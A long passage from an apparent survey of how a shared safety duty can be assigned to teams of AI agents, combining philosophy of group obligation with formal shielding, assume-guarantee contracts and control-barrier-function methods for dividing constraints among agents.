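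That makes the team a plausible candidate for agency, but a chess computer might be an intentional agent too, and nobody thinks it has moral duties. List sets stricter conditions for an entity to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs to assess its choices, and control which option it takes. He thinks companies can meet these conditions through bodies such as compliance departments and ethics committees. People can challenge a well-run company with moral reasons and get reasons back. List calls such a company "conversable", a term he borrows from Philip Pettit.

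List thought that the AI systems available when he wrote fell short of this. Language models have since made the outward signs of it easy to produce. An agent can discuss whether a release would be wrong, accept an objection and change its plan. On List's account, these signs don't settle the matter, because he treats our being able to interpret something as an agent as evidence of agency, not as agency itself.

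List also allows that a team could in principle have moral agency although none of its members does, if moral agency depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. He thinks it matters only whether an organisation responds to moral reasons, not how. That is his answer to the possible objection that a company can respond only because its employees can. If he is right, a team of simple agents could owe a duty even though its members are incapable of owing anything, which is the strongest sense in which a group can be bound when no single agent is.

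### Three kinds of team

Some agents work for different people and interact only through shared documents, calendars and code. A swarm of such agents has no common procedure, so on Collins's view it cannot owe anything as a group. It may not even be a coalition, because the members of a coalition must have the same goal, not just similar goals about themselves. Two tennis players who each want to win the match do not share a goal in this sense, and neither do two agents that are each trying to get their own user the best meeting slot.

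Wringe and Aas more readily accept that unorganised groups can have duties. A swarm whose agents can all read and write to one channel might pass the test that the group would succeed if its members were willing. But both accounts tie the group's duty to duties of its members. For Wringe, a group's obligation entails conditional obligations on the individuals in it. So if no single AI agent can have obligations, a swarm made up only of AI agents has none either.

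A swarm also changes from hour to hour. Aas reports that List and Pettit expect a group agent to be identifiable over time, though they allow that a looser set of people can act jointly once. So a swarm could at most have a duty that it can fulfil now, such as not restarting both servers in this window, and is a poor candidate for a duty to keep them from ever restarting together.

The sepsis team that Srinivasan and colleagues built is closer to a collective. A manager agent divides the work, and the coders follow its instructions. Collins allows one member's attitudes to determine the group's, as long as the group stays rational. But she also requires the group to decide in a different way from how any member decides for itself. If the coders only return code and the manager decides everything else, the team might be better described as one agent with eight helpers, and any duty would belong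 to the manager.

Whether such a team can take in moral reasons depends on which agent receives them. The manager could respond to the objection that a missed case may kill a patient by rewriting a module's specification, but a coder that receives only the specification could do little about it. A more serious difficulty is that the duty concerns the released system, and a classifier may miss its first case weeks after the run has ended, when no team is left to repair it. Collins counts consistency with earlier decisions as part of operating rationally, but if the harness also discards the team's records, the next run has no earlier decisions to be consistent with. Someone who is still there after the run ends must therefore hold the duty as well.

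A company can usually owe a duty, because it has standing procedures, people who can consider moral objections, and a continuous existence. When it puts AI agents into its teams, it becomes a "mixed group", a term Storrs-Fox uses in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. He argues that the remaining humans can still supply the group's moral understanding, but that the group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to that action. This requires humans in the right roles. If a company's staff approve a maintenance policy once a year while AI agents A and B choose restart times every night, the company might not meet this condition for a given outage. It is hard to tell, because the paper does not specify which roles are the right ones.

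Storrs-Fox argues that we can't avoid the question by holding only the human members responsible as a group, because they are not a group agent on their own. A company's left-handed employees, for comparison, have no goals or coordination of their own apart from the whole company, so they are not a group agent, and replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not make them one. This seems right for many companies, though not for one with a functioning board made up entirely of people.

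His conclusions concern culpability, and a company may have a duty even if it is not culpable for a breach. The company is the clearest case of the three for having a duty, but it still has to divide that duty up. Schulz notes that when a member of a group is itself a group, the problem of dividing the duty arises again at each level, here from the company to the operations team and from that team to A and B.

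### If no AI agent owes anything

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots cannot be morally responsible because they are products of engineering and so lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. List would reply that an agent's origins do not determine what it can do. Parents do much to shape a person, but the adult child is still a separate agent. People also design companies. Hakli and Mäkelä can accept the comparison with companies because, as List notes, they argue against the responsibility of collective agents too. But that would mean no aircraft manufacturer or health service could be responsible for anything as an organisation, which many people will find harder to believe than the claim about robots.

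A more modest objection is that today's AI agents and all-AI teams lack moral understanding, though future ones may have it. Nobody has shown this conclusively, but it is the safer assumption for a designer. If people wrongly treat an AI team as having a duty, the duty may fall to no one, whereas if they keep the duty themselves, someone is still looking after the patients even if the team turns out to be a moral agent.

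On that assumption, "the pair ought to ensure that exactly one server restarts" is a design requirement that people or their organisations have a duty to meet. The logic of group obligations still applies, since it needs only a function that marks each joint action as acceptable or not. But if the pair restarts both servers, it has malfunctioned rather than done wrong, and any wrong was done by whoever built, connected or approved the agents.

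Several of the philosophers' difficulties then disappear. The operator need not be fair to A and B, and can give A all the inconvenient work if that is safest, provided this does not unfairly burden A's customers. An agent also lacks a bodyguard's excuse for waiting until others move, so the operator can build one to go first. List makes a compatible proposal, though he does not rule out that machines can be responsible. He would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

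The duty to organise moves to the people behind the agents. Where one company runs both servers, it has a procedure and can adopt a plan. A swarm's agents may belong to hundreds of owners who have never met and are in much the same position as the strangers on the beach. Kahn (2023) argues that when masses of uncoordinated actions foreseeably cause significant harm, individuals primarily have a duty to collectivise. For the owners, this could mean agreeing on a protocol that all their agents follow. Until they do, Collins would say that each owner has a duty to respond to the others, and Aas would say that the owners may already have a duty together.

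## Turning a joint safety rule into rules for each agent

An operator can state a duty for a whole team, but each agent's software usually follows its own rules, so someone has to turn the joint rule into separate instructions for A and B. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications, have studied this problem for concurrent programs since the 1970s. More recently, some have applied the same ideas to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Their methods come with proofs, so one can work out what the operator loses by giving each agent a separate rule.

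### The duty as a formula

The server duties covered a single moment. To cover a whole run, engineers describe the run as a trace, a list of the facts that hold at each step, and write the duty as a formula that every possible trace must satisfy. Adalat and colleagues use the safety part of linear temporal logic. Its formulas combine basic facts and their negations with "and", "or" and two operators for time. X*p* means that *p* holds at the next step. *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does, or for ever if *q* never does. "Always *p*", written G*p*, is *p* W *false*. The "not both" duty becomes

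G(A is up ∨ B is up),

which means that at every step at least one of the servers is up. A rule about order, such as "B does not restart until A is back up", is (B does not restart) W (A is up).

If a safety formula is breached, the breach happens by some definite step and nothing later can undo it. "Somebody installs the fix within three steps" is a safety formula, and repeated use of X is enough to write it. "Somebody eventually installs the fix" is not, because even after a year without the fix, somebody might still install it tomorrow.

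### One gate for the whole team

A shield enforces such a formula by blocking unsafe actions before an agent takes them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes pre-shielding, which limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses, from post-shielding, which checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

A joint safety rule has to block actions that make a later breach unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. Similarly, if server A is certain to fail in ten minutes, B must not begin a twenty-minute restart now. Engineers therefore compute a shield by solving a game between the agents, treated as one player, and their environment.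 They start with all the states that comply with the rule and remove any state in which no joint action is certain to keep the system within the remaining states. They repeat this until no more states can be removed. The shield then allows only joint actions that keep the system inside the final set.

A central shield applies this test to the joint action. Under "not both", it allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If both agents ask to restart, it substitutes an allowed pair. Neither agent has a rule against restarting, and the team keeps all its safe options. The duty stays joint, and the action reading is true of it.

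But all the agents need instant communication with the gate, and the computation grows very quickly with team size. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that its central method failed to produce a shield for more than two agents on small grid maps. The same paper tries shields that each cover a block of the map instead of an agent, so that only agents in the same block need a common gate. In *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)*, shields merge when agents come close and split when they part. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that block shields save little computation if many agents interact. They also object that a closely related dynamic method cannot guarantee lasting safety, because it looks only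 a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Why separate rules must bind somebody

Suppose instead that each agent has its own shield and chooses without knowing what the others are choosing. Agent *i* may pick any action from its permitted set *Uᵢ*. Any combination of permitted actions can then occur, so the possible joint actions are exactly the product *U₁* × … × *Uₙ*. The team is certain to meet its duty only if this entire product lies inside the safe set.

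Separate shields that pass this test work like a closed plan, which always restricts some agent. So if the team can breach a duty, the shields must block at least one action by at least one agent, however clever the agents are and however the engineers compute the shields.

The number of safe options the team loses depends on the duty. In the table, each agent either restarts or waits, and the third column gives the size of the largest product that fits inside the safe set.

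| Duty | Safe joint actions | Kept by separate shields | Agents bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not both, two servers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| At least one, two servers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly one, two servers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Never all ten servers at once | 1,023 | 512 | 1 |
| At most one of ten servers | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| An even number of ten servers | 512 | 1 | 10 |

Under "at most one of ten", only one agent can have a free choice, and the other nine have to wait. The last row is adapted from an example by Melcer and colleagues, in which an even number of agents must pick a certain action. Any agent with a free choice could make that number odd, so separate shields have to determine what all ten do.

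The action reading can still be true if something couples the agents' choices, such as a central gate or communication. If A announces its choice first, B's permitted set can be {0, 1} when A waits and {0} when A restarts, which restores all three safe pairs under "not both". B then has a conditional rule, but that rule requires no particular action until A has moved. A gate leaves the agents unbound only if it controls the restart command itself. If it just hands out a lock that the agents are supposed to respect, each agent has its own rule not to restart without the lock.

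Separate shields can also restrict agents in turn. If A is free one week and B the next, one of them is bound at any given moment, but neither is bound all the time. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a fixed sequence of this kind for two "blind" agents that must each reach a target on a small grid without colliding. The agents' observations never change, so no rule of the form "if you observe this, do that" can keep them apart. They can avoid colliding by following a sequence of moves agreed in advance, because each agent only has to count its steps.

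### Giving one agent right of way

Melcer and colleagues split a central shield into one shield per agent. In each state, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and permits each agent only its own part of it. It then tries to add more actions, one agent at a time, and keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe.

With "not both", suppose the algorithm starts from (0,0). Letting A restart adds only (1,0), which is safe, so A can choose freely. Letting B restart too would add (0,1) and (1,1). Because (1,1) is an outage, the algorithm rejects the addition and B has to wait. If it had considered B first, B would have been free and A restricted. Here an arbitrary order, rather than the safe set, determines which agent is restricted. Melcer and colleagues say the unrestricted agent has "right of way".

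Each separate shield must also keep track of its own state without being told what the other agents did. Melcer and colleagues imagine agents that each control a valve and can observe only the flow of water. When no water flows, a valve may be closed, or it may be open and dry by chance. If the right next move depends on which is true, the central shield cannot be divided exactly into separate shields.

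They tested the method on pairs of agents that had to avoid collisions on grid maps. Each agent had five actions, making 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of these and the separate shields 22.07, about 5 per cent fewer. In a second task, in which the agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81, a difference of about 4 per cent. Agents with either kind of shield committed no violations in testing, while unshielded agents in the hardest version averaged 115.7 violations over 100 episodes. The rewards were mostly similar.

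These averages understate how much the separate shields restrict agents in the states where the duty matters. They include states where two agents are at opposite ends of a map and can do almost anything safely. When agents are close together, the separate shields let at most one of them move into a contested area.

Splitting a joint rule limits agents even more when they have poor information. Yang and Yoshida always choose the largest safe product, and they tested agents that moved at random among their permitted actions. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 72.7 per cent of runs. A very cautious shield prevented every collision, but mostly by making the agents stand still, and both reached their targets in only 5.1 per cent of runs. A more permissive shield also prevented every collision, and both agents reached their targets in 92.9 per cent of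 runs when they could observe cells up to two steps away. When they could observe nothing around them, that success rate fell to 29.5 per cent, and in 32.5 per cent of runs the shield eventually had no action for some agent that was guaranteed to be safe.

What each agent can observe also affects which agent the designer should bind. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example in which two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The designer can fix agent 2's action and let agent 1 adapt, but fixing agent 1's action fails because agent 2 would have to adapt to a difference it cannot observe. When agents observe different things, the general problem of finding separate shields is undecidable,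 meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The paper's method always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when a suitable set of shields exists.

### Promises in a fixed order

A central shield has to exist before it can be split. Brorholt and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning to avoid building one. They give each agent a local safety property and compute its shield separately, assuming that certain other agents will satisfy their own properties.

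Their main example is a line of cars, in which each car except the first has its own agent. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. No shield for a car in the middle can guarantee that it keeps the right distance from the car in front, because the car behind might hit it. Both cars would then stop dead, and the damaged middle car could no longer keep up with the one ahead.

The solution is to set the guarantees in order, starting with the last car. It relies on no other car and guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead. That car assumes this and makes the same guarantee to the car ahead of it, and so on up the line. Each car relies only on guarantees earlier in the order, so the reasoning is not circular. If all the local shields exist and are compatible, the whole line is safe, and the cars never need to communicate.

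This saves a great deal of computation. With three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate ones took 3 seconds. With the original gap, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and they reused it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

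The rules for individual agents may have to require more than the shared rule does. In a second example, ten chemical units pass material to one another, and two of them supply customers. The shared rule is that no tank overflows and that the two tanks supplying customers never run dry. One of those two units cannot guarantee on its own that its tank won't run dry, because its outside supplier may not be able to meet the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require every unit to avoid running dry. The other eight units have this added duty only because other units depend on them.

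Brorholt and colleagues chose these promises by hand and call finding them "an art". The promises must also be ordered so that no agent relies on a later one. Suppose two robots carry a beam, and each can keep its end steady only if the other does. Whichever robot came first would have to keep its end steady no matter what its partner did, which it cannot do.

### Promises that support one another

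Adalat and colleagues allow such mutual reliance. They define a contract as a list of promises ⟨*φ₁*, …, *φₙ*⟩, one for each agent. Each *φᵢ* is a safety formula about facts in agent *i*'s own vocabulary, and agent *i* may assume all the other promises hold. In one contract for the rule "not both", A promises nothing and B promises always to wait.

Reasoning in a circle is risky, though. "I will keep my promise if you keep yours" is true of two agents who both break their promises. A contract therefore has to pass two tests before anyone uses it:

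- The promises taken together must logically imply the shared duty.
- The agents must be able to keep all their promises from the starting state onwards, whatever the environment does, while choosing independently.

For the second test, the method turns each promise into a monitor, a small machine that enters a "bad" state once its promise can no longer be kept. It combines the monitors with a model of the environment. It then removes every combined state that is bad, along with every state in which it cannot give each agent a set of actions such that any combination of their choices is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, the method certifies the contract and gives each agent a set of permitted actions for each remaining state.

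The safety proof proceeds one time step at a time. The team starts in a surviving state, and every permitted combination leads to another surviving state, so no promise is broken and the shared duty holds throughout. No agent's promise has to come first, because the method checks the whole list at once.

Contracts change which product of permitted actions the team uses, but the product constraint still applies at every step. Adalat and colleagues compare contracts with separate shields that permit an action only if it is safe whatever the others do. Under "not both", those shields leave only (0,0), even if the team would do best with (1,0). B's promise to wait makes (1,0) available. Right of way could also make (1,0) available in this small example if the arbitrary choices favoured A, but a contract lets the designer choose the restriction for its usefulness to the team and extend it over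 time. Under "exactly one", shields that assume nothing about the others permit no action, because restarting and waiting can each break the rule.

Before training, the software lists candidate contracts up to a fixed limit and keeps those that pass both tests. During training, it treats the choice among these certified contracts as a multi-armed bandit problem. The agents train under one contract for a block of episodes, usually five or ten, and the software records the team's average reward. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest recent average plus a bonus for contracts it has tried less often. Older results count for less because the rewards change as the agents learn. The software switches contracts only between episodes and never uses an uncertified one, so the safety proof covers training as well as later use.

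Adalat and colleagues compared 15 variants of learning algorithms in six simulated environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The table below shows how many contracts they considered and how many they certified. The last column shows whether ordinary separate shields could enforce the same duty.

| Environment | Shared duty | Considered | Certified | Separate shields possible? |
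|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Every gap stays within limits | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connector | Nobody blocks another agent's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Flatland | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-based foraging | No agent tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Pressure plate | The runner always has a way back until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 | no |
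| RWARE | Warehouse robots make way for one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | no |

In the pressure-plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. If a holder steps off, the runner may be trapped. A separate shield for the runner has to guard against this, so it never lets the runner through a door, and the runner cannot finish its task. Under the contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. The contract thus turns a duty that directly concerns only the runner's position into one for the two holders.

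Where separate shields were possible, contracts earned more reward than separate shields and came close to the performance of a shielded central controller. Adalat and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of rewards. Training took about as long as with separate shields, not counting the time to build the list of contracts.

The standard versions of all six tasks have only two or three learning agents, while Brorholt and colleagues handled nine in the line of cars and ten in the chemical plant. The certification step still combines all the monitors with a model of the whole environment, so planning is centralized even though the agents later act separately. The search also covers only simple promises, because its depth limit allows little beyond "always *p*", and it will never find a useful promise outside its list of candidates. In the pressure-plate task, the software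 considered only two candidates, which is close to writing the contract by hand.

### A shared duty beside individual goals

In practice, agents usually have tasks of their own as well as a shared duty, and some ways of meeting the duty cost one agent more than another. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, keep the two apart in the specification. In their example, two vehicles can deliver goods to a building site and a third provides video. The score for the whole system is

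⅙*φ₁* + ⅙*φ₂* + ⅙*φ₃* + ½*Ψ*,

where each *φᵢ* measures how well vehicle *i* meets its own requirements and *Ψ* is the shared duty. After every call from the site, the video vehicle and at least one delivery vehicle must arrive within two time steps. A delivery vehicle's own score falls to ½ if it ever travels in bad weather, and to 0 if from some point on it never spends two steps in a row at its base.

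If the weather is always bad and the calls never stop, the best possible total is ⅚. The delivery vehicles can share the trips and score ½ each, or one can make all the trips and score 0 while the other scores 1. Both arrangements are equally good for the system, even though the vehicles' individual scores differ greatly. The contract specifies which arrangements are allowed and what each agent may assume about the others.

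The obligations in these contracts are conditional. If the other agents' behaviour makes an agent's allowed share impossible, it only has to do as well as it can on its own task. This is reasonable for deliveries, but the designer of a medical system might want an agent to do more when the others fail.

With a weighted score, breaching the shared duty can also raise the total. In the bad-weather case, answering the calls lowers the delivery vehicles' local scores by a combined amount equal to one full score. If *Ψ* had weight *w* and the local goals shared the rest equally, ignoring the calls would give a higher total whenever *w* was less than (1 − *w*)/3, that is, below ¼. A designer who regards the shared duty as absolute should not include it in a weighted sum. If the duty is a numerical limit, such as a cap on total risk, the designer can instead divide that limit among the agents.

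Dewes and Dimitrova prove that any system that satisfies one of their contracts achieves the best score its environment permits, and that every system that achieves that score satisfies some contract. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the contract in the proof prescribes each agent's exact program. In their tests, contracts helped most with complicated specifications. Checking the delivery system took 329 seconds by contract, while checking it as a whole ran past the 30-minute limit. After a change to one agent, rechecking the delivery system took 24 seconds. Several smaller systems were faster to check as a whole.

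### From small models to language-model agents

All these guarantees depend on a finite model of the environment, and they fail if the model is wrong. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of the models for their small grid tasks, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead have the software learn a shield without a model or a written specification. This removes the need for hand-made models, but it also leaves no specification to check the result against.

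Language-model agents are even harder to shield, because their actions include any text they might write. The most promising place for a shield is the tool call, a structured command that an agent uses to act on other software. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that rejects a call if an earlier step, such as authentication, is missing. *MENTOR* (2026) presents a shield that blocks calls violating a written procedure and advises the agent on how to proceed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to the sequence of calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit.

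These contracts and rules constrain one agent's calls. Extending them to A and B looks feasible, since "restart" is a single command that a gate can intercept. It is much less clear how to extend them to the sepsis team, whose agents act by writing code. Each coder could promise something about its module's outputs, but together the promises would have to imply that the finished classifier misses no cases, which depends on patients as well as software. Without proof that the promises imply this, the operator has to test the whole system and watch for breaches after release.

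*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this field, finds no general method for verifying teams of agents piece by piece that works regardless of how the agents are connected. It recommends a contract for each agent and suggests starting with the messages agents exchange, which engineers can already check for problems such as deadlock or an agent gaining permissions it should not have.

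## Dividing one safety constraint among several agents

Robots and aircraft that must not collide share a duty that can be measured. The distance between two of them shows how close they are to a breach, and either one can change how fast that distance shrinks. A separate rule about restarts can only allow or forbid a restart, but an engineer can divide the acceleration needed to avoid a collision, assigning 30 per cent to one agent and 70 per cent to the other, and can calculate how much each share restricts that agent's movement.

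### Limiting how fast a margin shrinks

Control engineers usually enforce a safety constraint with a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the safety margin. It is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it is not. In the simplest version, *h* may fall by no more than γ*h* per second, where the designer chooses the number γ. If *h* is a car's distance from a wall, for example, the car's speed toward the wall may be at most γ times that distance. The permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as *h* does, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

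A safety filter applies this rule. The agent's ordinary controller proposes a "nominal" control, such as full speed towards a goal, and the filter finds the closest control that obeys the rule. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) contrast this filter with a shield, which can switch abruptly from normal driving to full braking.

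For two agents at positions *p₁* and *p₂*, the margin is *h* = |*p₁* − *p₂*|² − *R*², where *R* is the smallest permitted distance. Accelerations affect *h* only through its second derivative, so engineers apply the rule twice, first to *h* and then to a combination of *h* and its rate of change. With gains λ₁ and λ₂, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, arrive at

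*ḧ* + (λ₁ + λ₂)*ḣ* + λ₁λ₂*h* ≥ 0.

Suppose two robots on a line are 1 metre apart and closing at 1 metre per second, and must stay at least half a metre apart. Robot 1 is on the right, *u₁* and *u₂* are their accelerations to the right, and the gains are 4 and 2. Then *h* = 0.75, *ḣ* = −2 and *ḧ* = 2 + 2*u₁* − 2*u₂*, and the rule becomes

2*u₁* − 2*u₂* ≥ 4.

The robots must accelerate apart by a combined 2 metres per second squared. If there is no limit on acceleration, then whatever acceleration one robot chooses, the other can choose one that makes the pair safe, so the action reading is true of this constraint.

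### Three ways to meet one constraint

Suppose both robots would rather not accelerate at all, and the cost is *u₁*² + *u₂*².

| Arrangement | *u₁* | *u₂* | 2*u₁* − 2*u₂* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Robot 1 does everything | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Each assumes the other will do nothing | 2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |

The even split has the lowest total squared effort, because squaring penalises concentrated effort. In the last row, each robot does the whole job, so they push apart twice as hard as necessary. An uneven split can be better when one robot's effort matters more. If robot 1 carries a fragile load and its squared effort counts three times as much, the pair with the lowest weighted total is (0.5, −1.5), with robot 1 doing a quarter of the avoiding.

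In general, giving robot 1 a share θ replaces the joint constraint with two separate ones, 2*u₁* ≥ 4θ and −2*u₂* ≥ 4(1 − θ). Adding them gives back the original, so any θ between 0 and 1 is safe if both robots can and do keep to their shares. Sah and Keshavan (2026) prove in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* that this still holds if the designer recalculates the shares at every moment.

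As with separate shields, the team loses some safe options and the action reading is no longer true. The pair (3, 1) satisfies the joint constraint, but the even split forbids it because robot 2 is accelerating towards robot 1.

### Giving each constraint to one agent

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, assign each constraint whole. They want to avoid the waste in the table's last row, which gets worse in a crowd where every agent reacts to every neighbour. Let *zᵢⱼ* be 1 if agent *i* takes the constraint between *i* and *j*, and 0 if it does not. The coverage condition is

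*zᵢⱼ* + *zⱼᵢ* ≥ 1,

so at least one agent of each pair must take the constraint.

The cost of giving it to agent *i* is the smallest squared change to *i*'s nominal control that would meet the constraint, given an estimate of what *j* will do:

*J* = (*b* − *a*·*u*ₙₒₘ)₊² / |*a*|².

Here *a* is the vector that multiplies *i*'s acceleration in the constraint, *b* is the amount *i* has to supply, and the plus sign means a negative number counts as zero. In the example, *J* is (4 − 0)²/2² = 4 for either robot. An integer program, an optimisation over whole-number choices, picks the assignment with the lowest total *J* that satisfies coverage. Each agent then runs a reduced filter containing only the constraints assigned to it.

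Each coverage requirement in this program involves only one pair of agents, and the costs add up, so the best assignment gives each constraint to whichever of its two agents can meet it at lower cost. An earlier auction version, *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), sets a harder problem because it also limits how many constraints one agent may take. Neighbours send each other their values of *J* as bids, and the lower bidder takes the constraint unless it has reached its limit. If neither agent can meet the constraint within its acceleration limits, both enforce it until one of them can. Autenrieb and Spiller simulated 3, 8 and 20 agents in a six-metre square and reported that the agents kept safely apart, but gave no numerical comparison with other methods.

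In the 2026 version, Autenrieb and colleagues simulated 100 agents with random starting points and goals. When every agent enforced all its constraints, the last one reached its goal after 22.60 seconds. With assignment, this took 7.50 seconds, the paths were smoother, and the agents deviated less in total from their nominal controls. The simulation did not include limits on acceleration.

The comparison, though, is with redundant enforcement rather than with a good split. In the two-robot example, assignment takes half as much control effort as double enforcement but twice as much as an even split. Autenrieb and colleagues start with a larger problem in which one computer chooses all the accelerations and assignments together. The assignments make no difference in that problem, since each pair's constraint has to hold whichever robot takes it, and the two robots would get the even split,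 with accelerations of (1, −1). They turn to assignment because the larger problem is too slow to solve in real time.

### What the released agent still owes

If robot 1 takes the constraint, robot 2's filter no longer contains it. Suppose robot 2 now accelerates towards robot 1 at 1, to reach its goal sooner or to get away from a third robot. Robot 1 accelerates away at its assigned 2. The total is 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, half of what the constraint requires, even though robot 1 has fully complied with its filter.

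The safety theorem for the assignment method excludes this case by assuming that each released agent's action is no worse for the separation than the other agent estimated. With an estimate of zero, robot 2 must keep *u₂* ≤ 0. The reduced filter doesn't enforce this, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to put the condition back into robot 2's filter or show that it holds for some other reason.

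Some estimates are unsafe when only one agent enforces the constraint. Both papers suggest that agents that communicate may assume a neighbour will mirror them, so that *u₂* = −*u₁*. If both robots enforce the constraint under this assumption, the result is the even split. If only robot 1 enforces it, robot 1 accelerates at 1, expecting robot 2 to do the same in the other direction. But robot 2, released from the constraint, does nothing, so the total is again 2 instead of 4. The 2026 theorem rules out such an estimate, but the auction paper has no corresponding condition.

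If a designer released robot 2 from the constraint completely, robot 1 would have to allow for the worst that robot 2 could do. If neither robot can accelerate at more than *m*, robot 1 would need *u₁* ≥ *m* + 2, which is beyond its limit. So when two identical robots have to push apart, neither can guarantee the constraint alone, and the outcome reading is true of them as a matter of physics.

A robot can prepare for the worst earlier by keeping well away from everyone, but this makes it less likely to reach its goal. Kim and colleagues tested a filter that treats neighbours as worst-case moving obstacles. With 20 or 30 robots, fewer than 5 per cent reached their goals in the time allowed, and many froze on the way. There may be no alternative when neighbours are hostile. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) builds a barrier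 for aircraft evading pursuers, which will not commit to helping avoid a collision.

Among cooperating agents, a released agent still has a weaker duty not to make things worse. What counts as "worse" depends on the baseline. In Sah and Keshavan's formula, an agent with a zero share may not use its controls to reduce the margin. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) measures from the agent's own nominal control, which is more lenient towards aggressive agents. If robot 2's nominal control is an acceleration of 1 towards robot 1, a full release allows it, and robot 1 has to accelerate at 3 instead of 2. Under that rule, an agent can shift work onto its neighbour by choosing a more aggressive nominal control.

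### Shares that an agent cannot carry out

The safety theorem also assumes that every agent's local problem has a solution. This can fail with three robots in a row. Call them L, M and R, from left to right, and suppose each neighbouring pair must accelerate apart at a combined rate of at least 2. Under an even split, M must accelerate at 1 or more to the right, away from L, and at 1 or more to the left, away from R, which is impossible. If L and R instead take full responsibility for their constraints with M, they can each accelerate away at 2 while M does not accelerate.

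The assignment costs do not distinguish safe assignments from unsafe ones. Each constraint costs 4 whichever robot takes it, so the four ways of giving each constraint to one robot all cost 8. Only the assignment that gives one constraint to L and the other to R is safe. If M takes both, its local problem has no solution. If M takes only one, it moves towards the robot on its other side, which assumed M would stay put.

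Sah and Keshavan calculate the shares that leave the worst-placed agent as much room as possible. They use a linear program that takes in the state of the whole team, and then send each agent its shares. They tested fleets of 6 to 12 simulated vehicles that could accelerate only in the direction they were facing. In fleets of unequal vehicles, local problems had no solution at 51.0 per cent of control steps with equal shares and at 6.2 per cent with calculated shares. The figure for a central filter was 5.6 per cent. Calculated shares also reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

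Kim and colleagues propose basing shares on each vehicle's ability to manoeuvre. Their method did hardly better than equal shares in that test, although it had shown a clear benefit in their own simulations. In those simulations, with 30 robots of five types, it cut unsolvable local problems from 3.48 to 1.92 per cent, and from 13.47 to 6.62 per cent for robots that could only drive forwards. The results probably differ because the method handles one pair at a time, while the trouble in a dense crowd comes from several constraints on the same agent, as with M.

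Sometimes a safe joint action exists but no set of shares works. Suppose L has broken down and cannot move. M must then accelerate at 2 or more to get away from L, and R at 4 or more to get away from M. The joint action (0, 2, 4) is safe. But a share between 0 and 1 never lets M accelerate towards R, so R would have to take 200 per cent of the constraint it shares with M. The kind of contract engineers write for shields doesn't have this limit, because M can promise to accelerate at no more than 2 and R at no less than 4.

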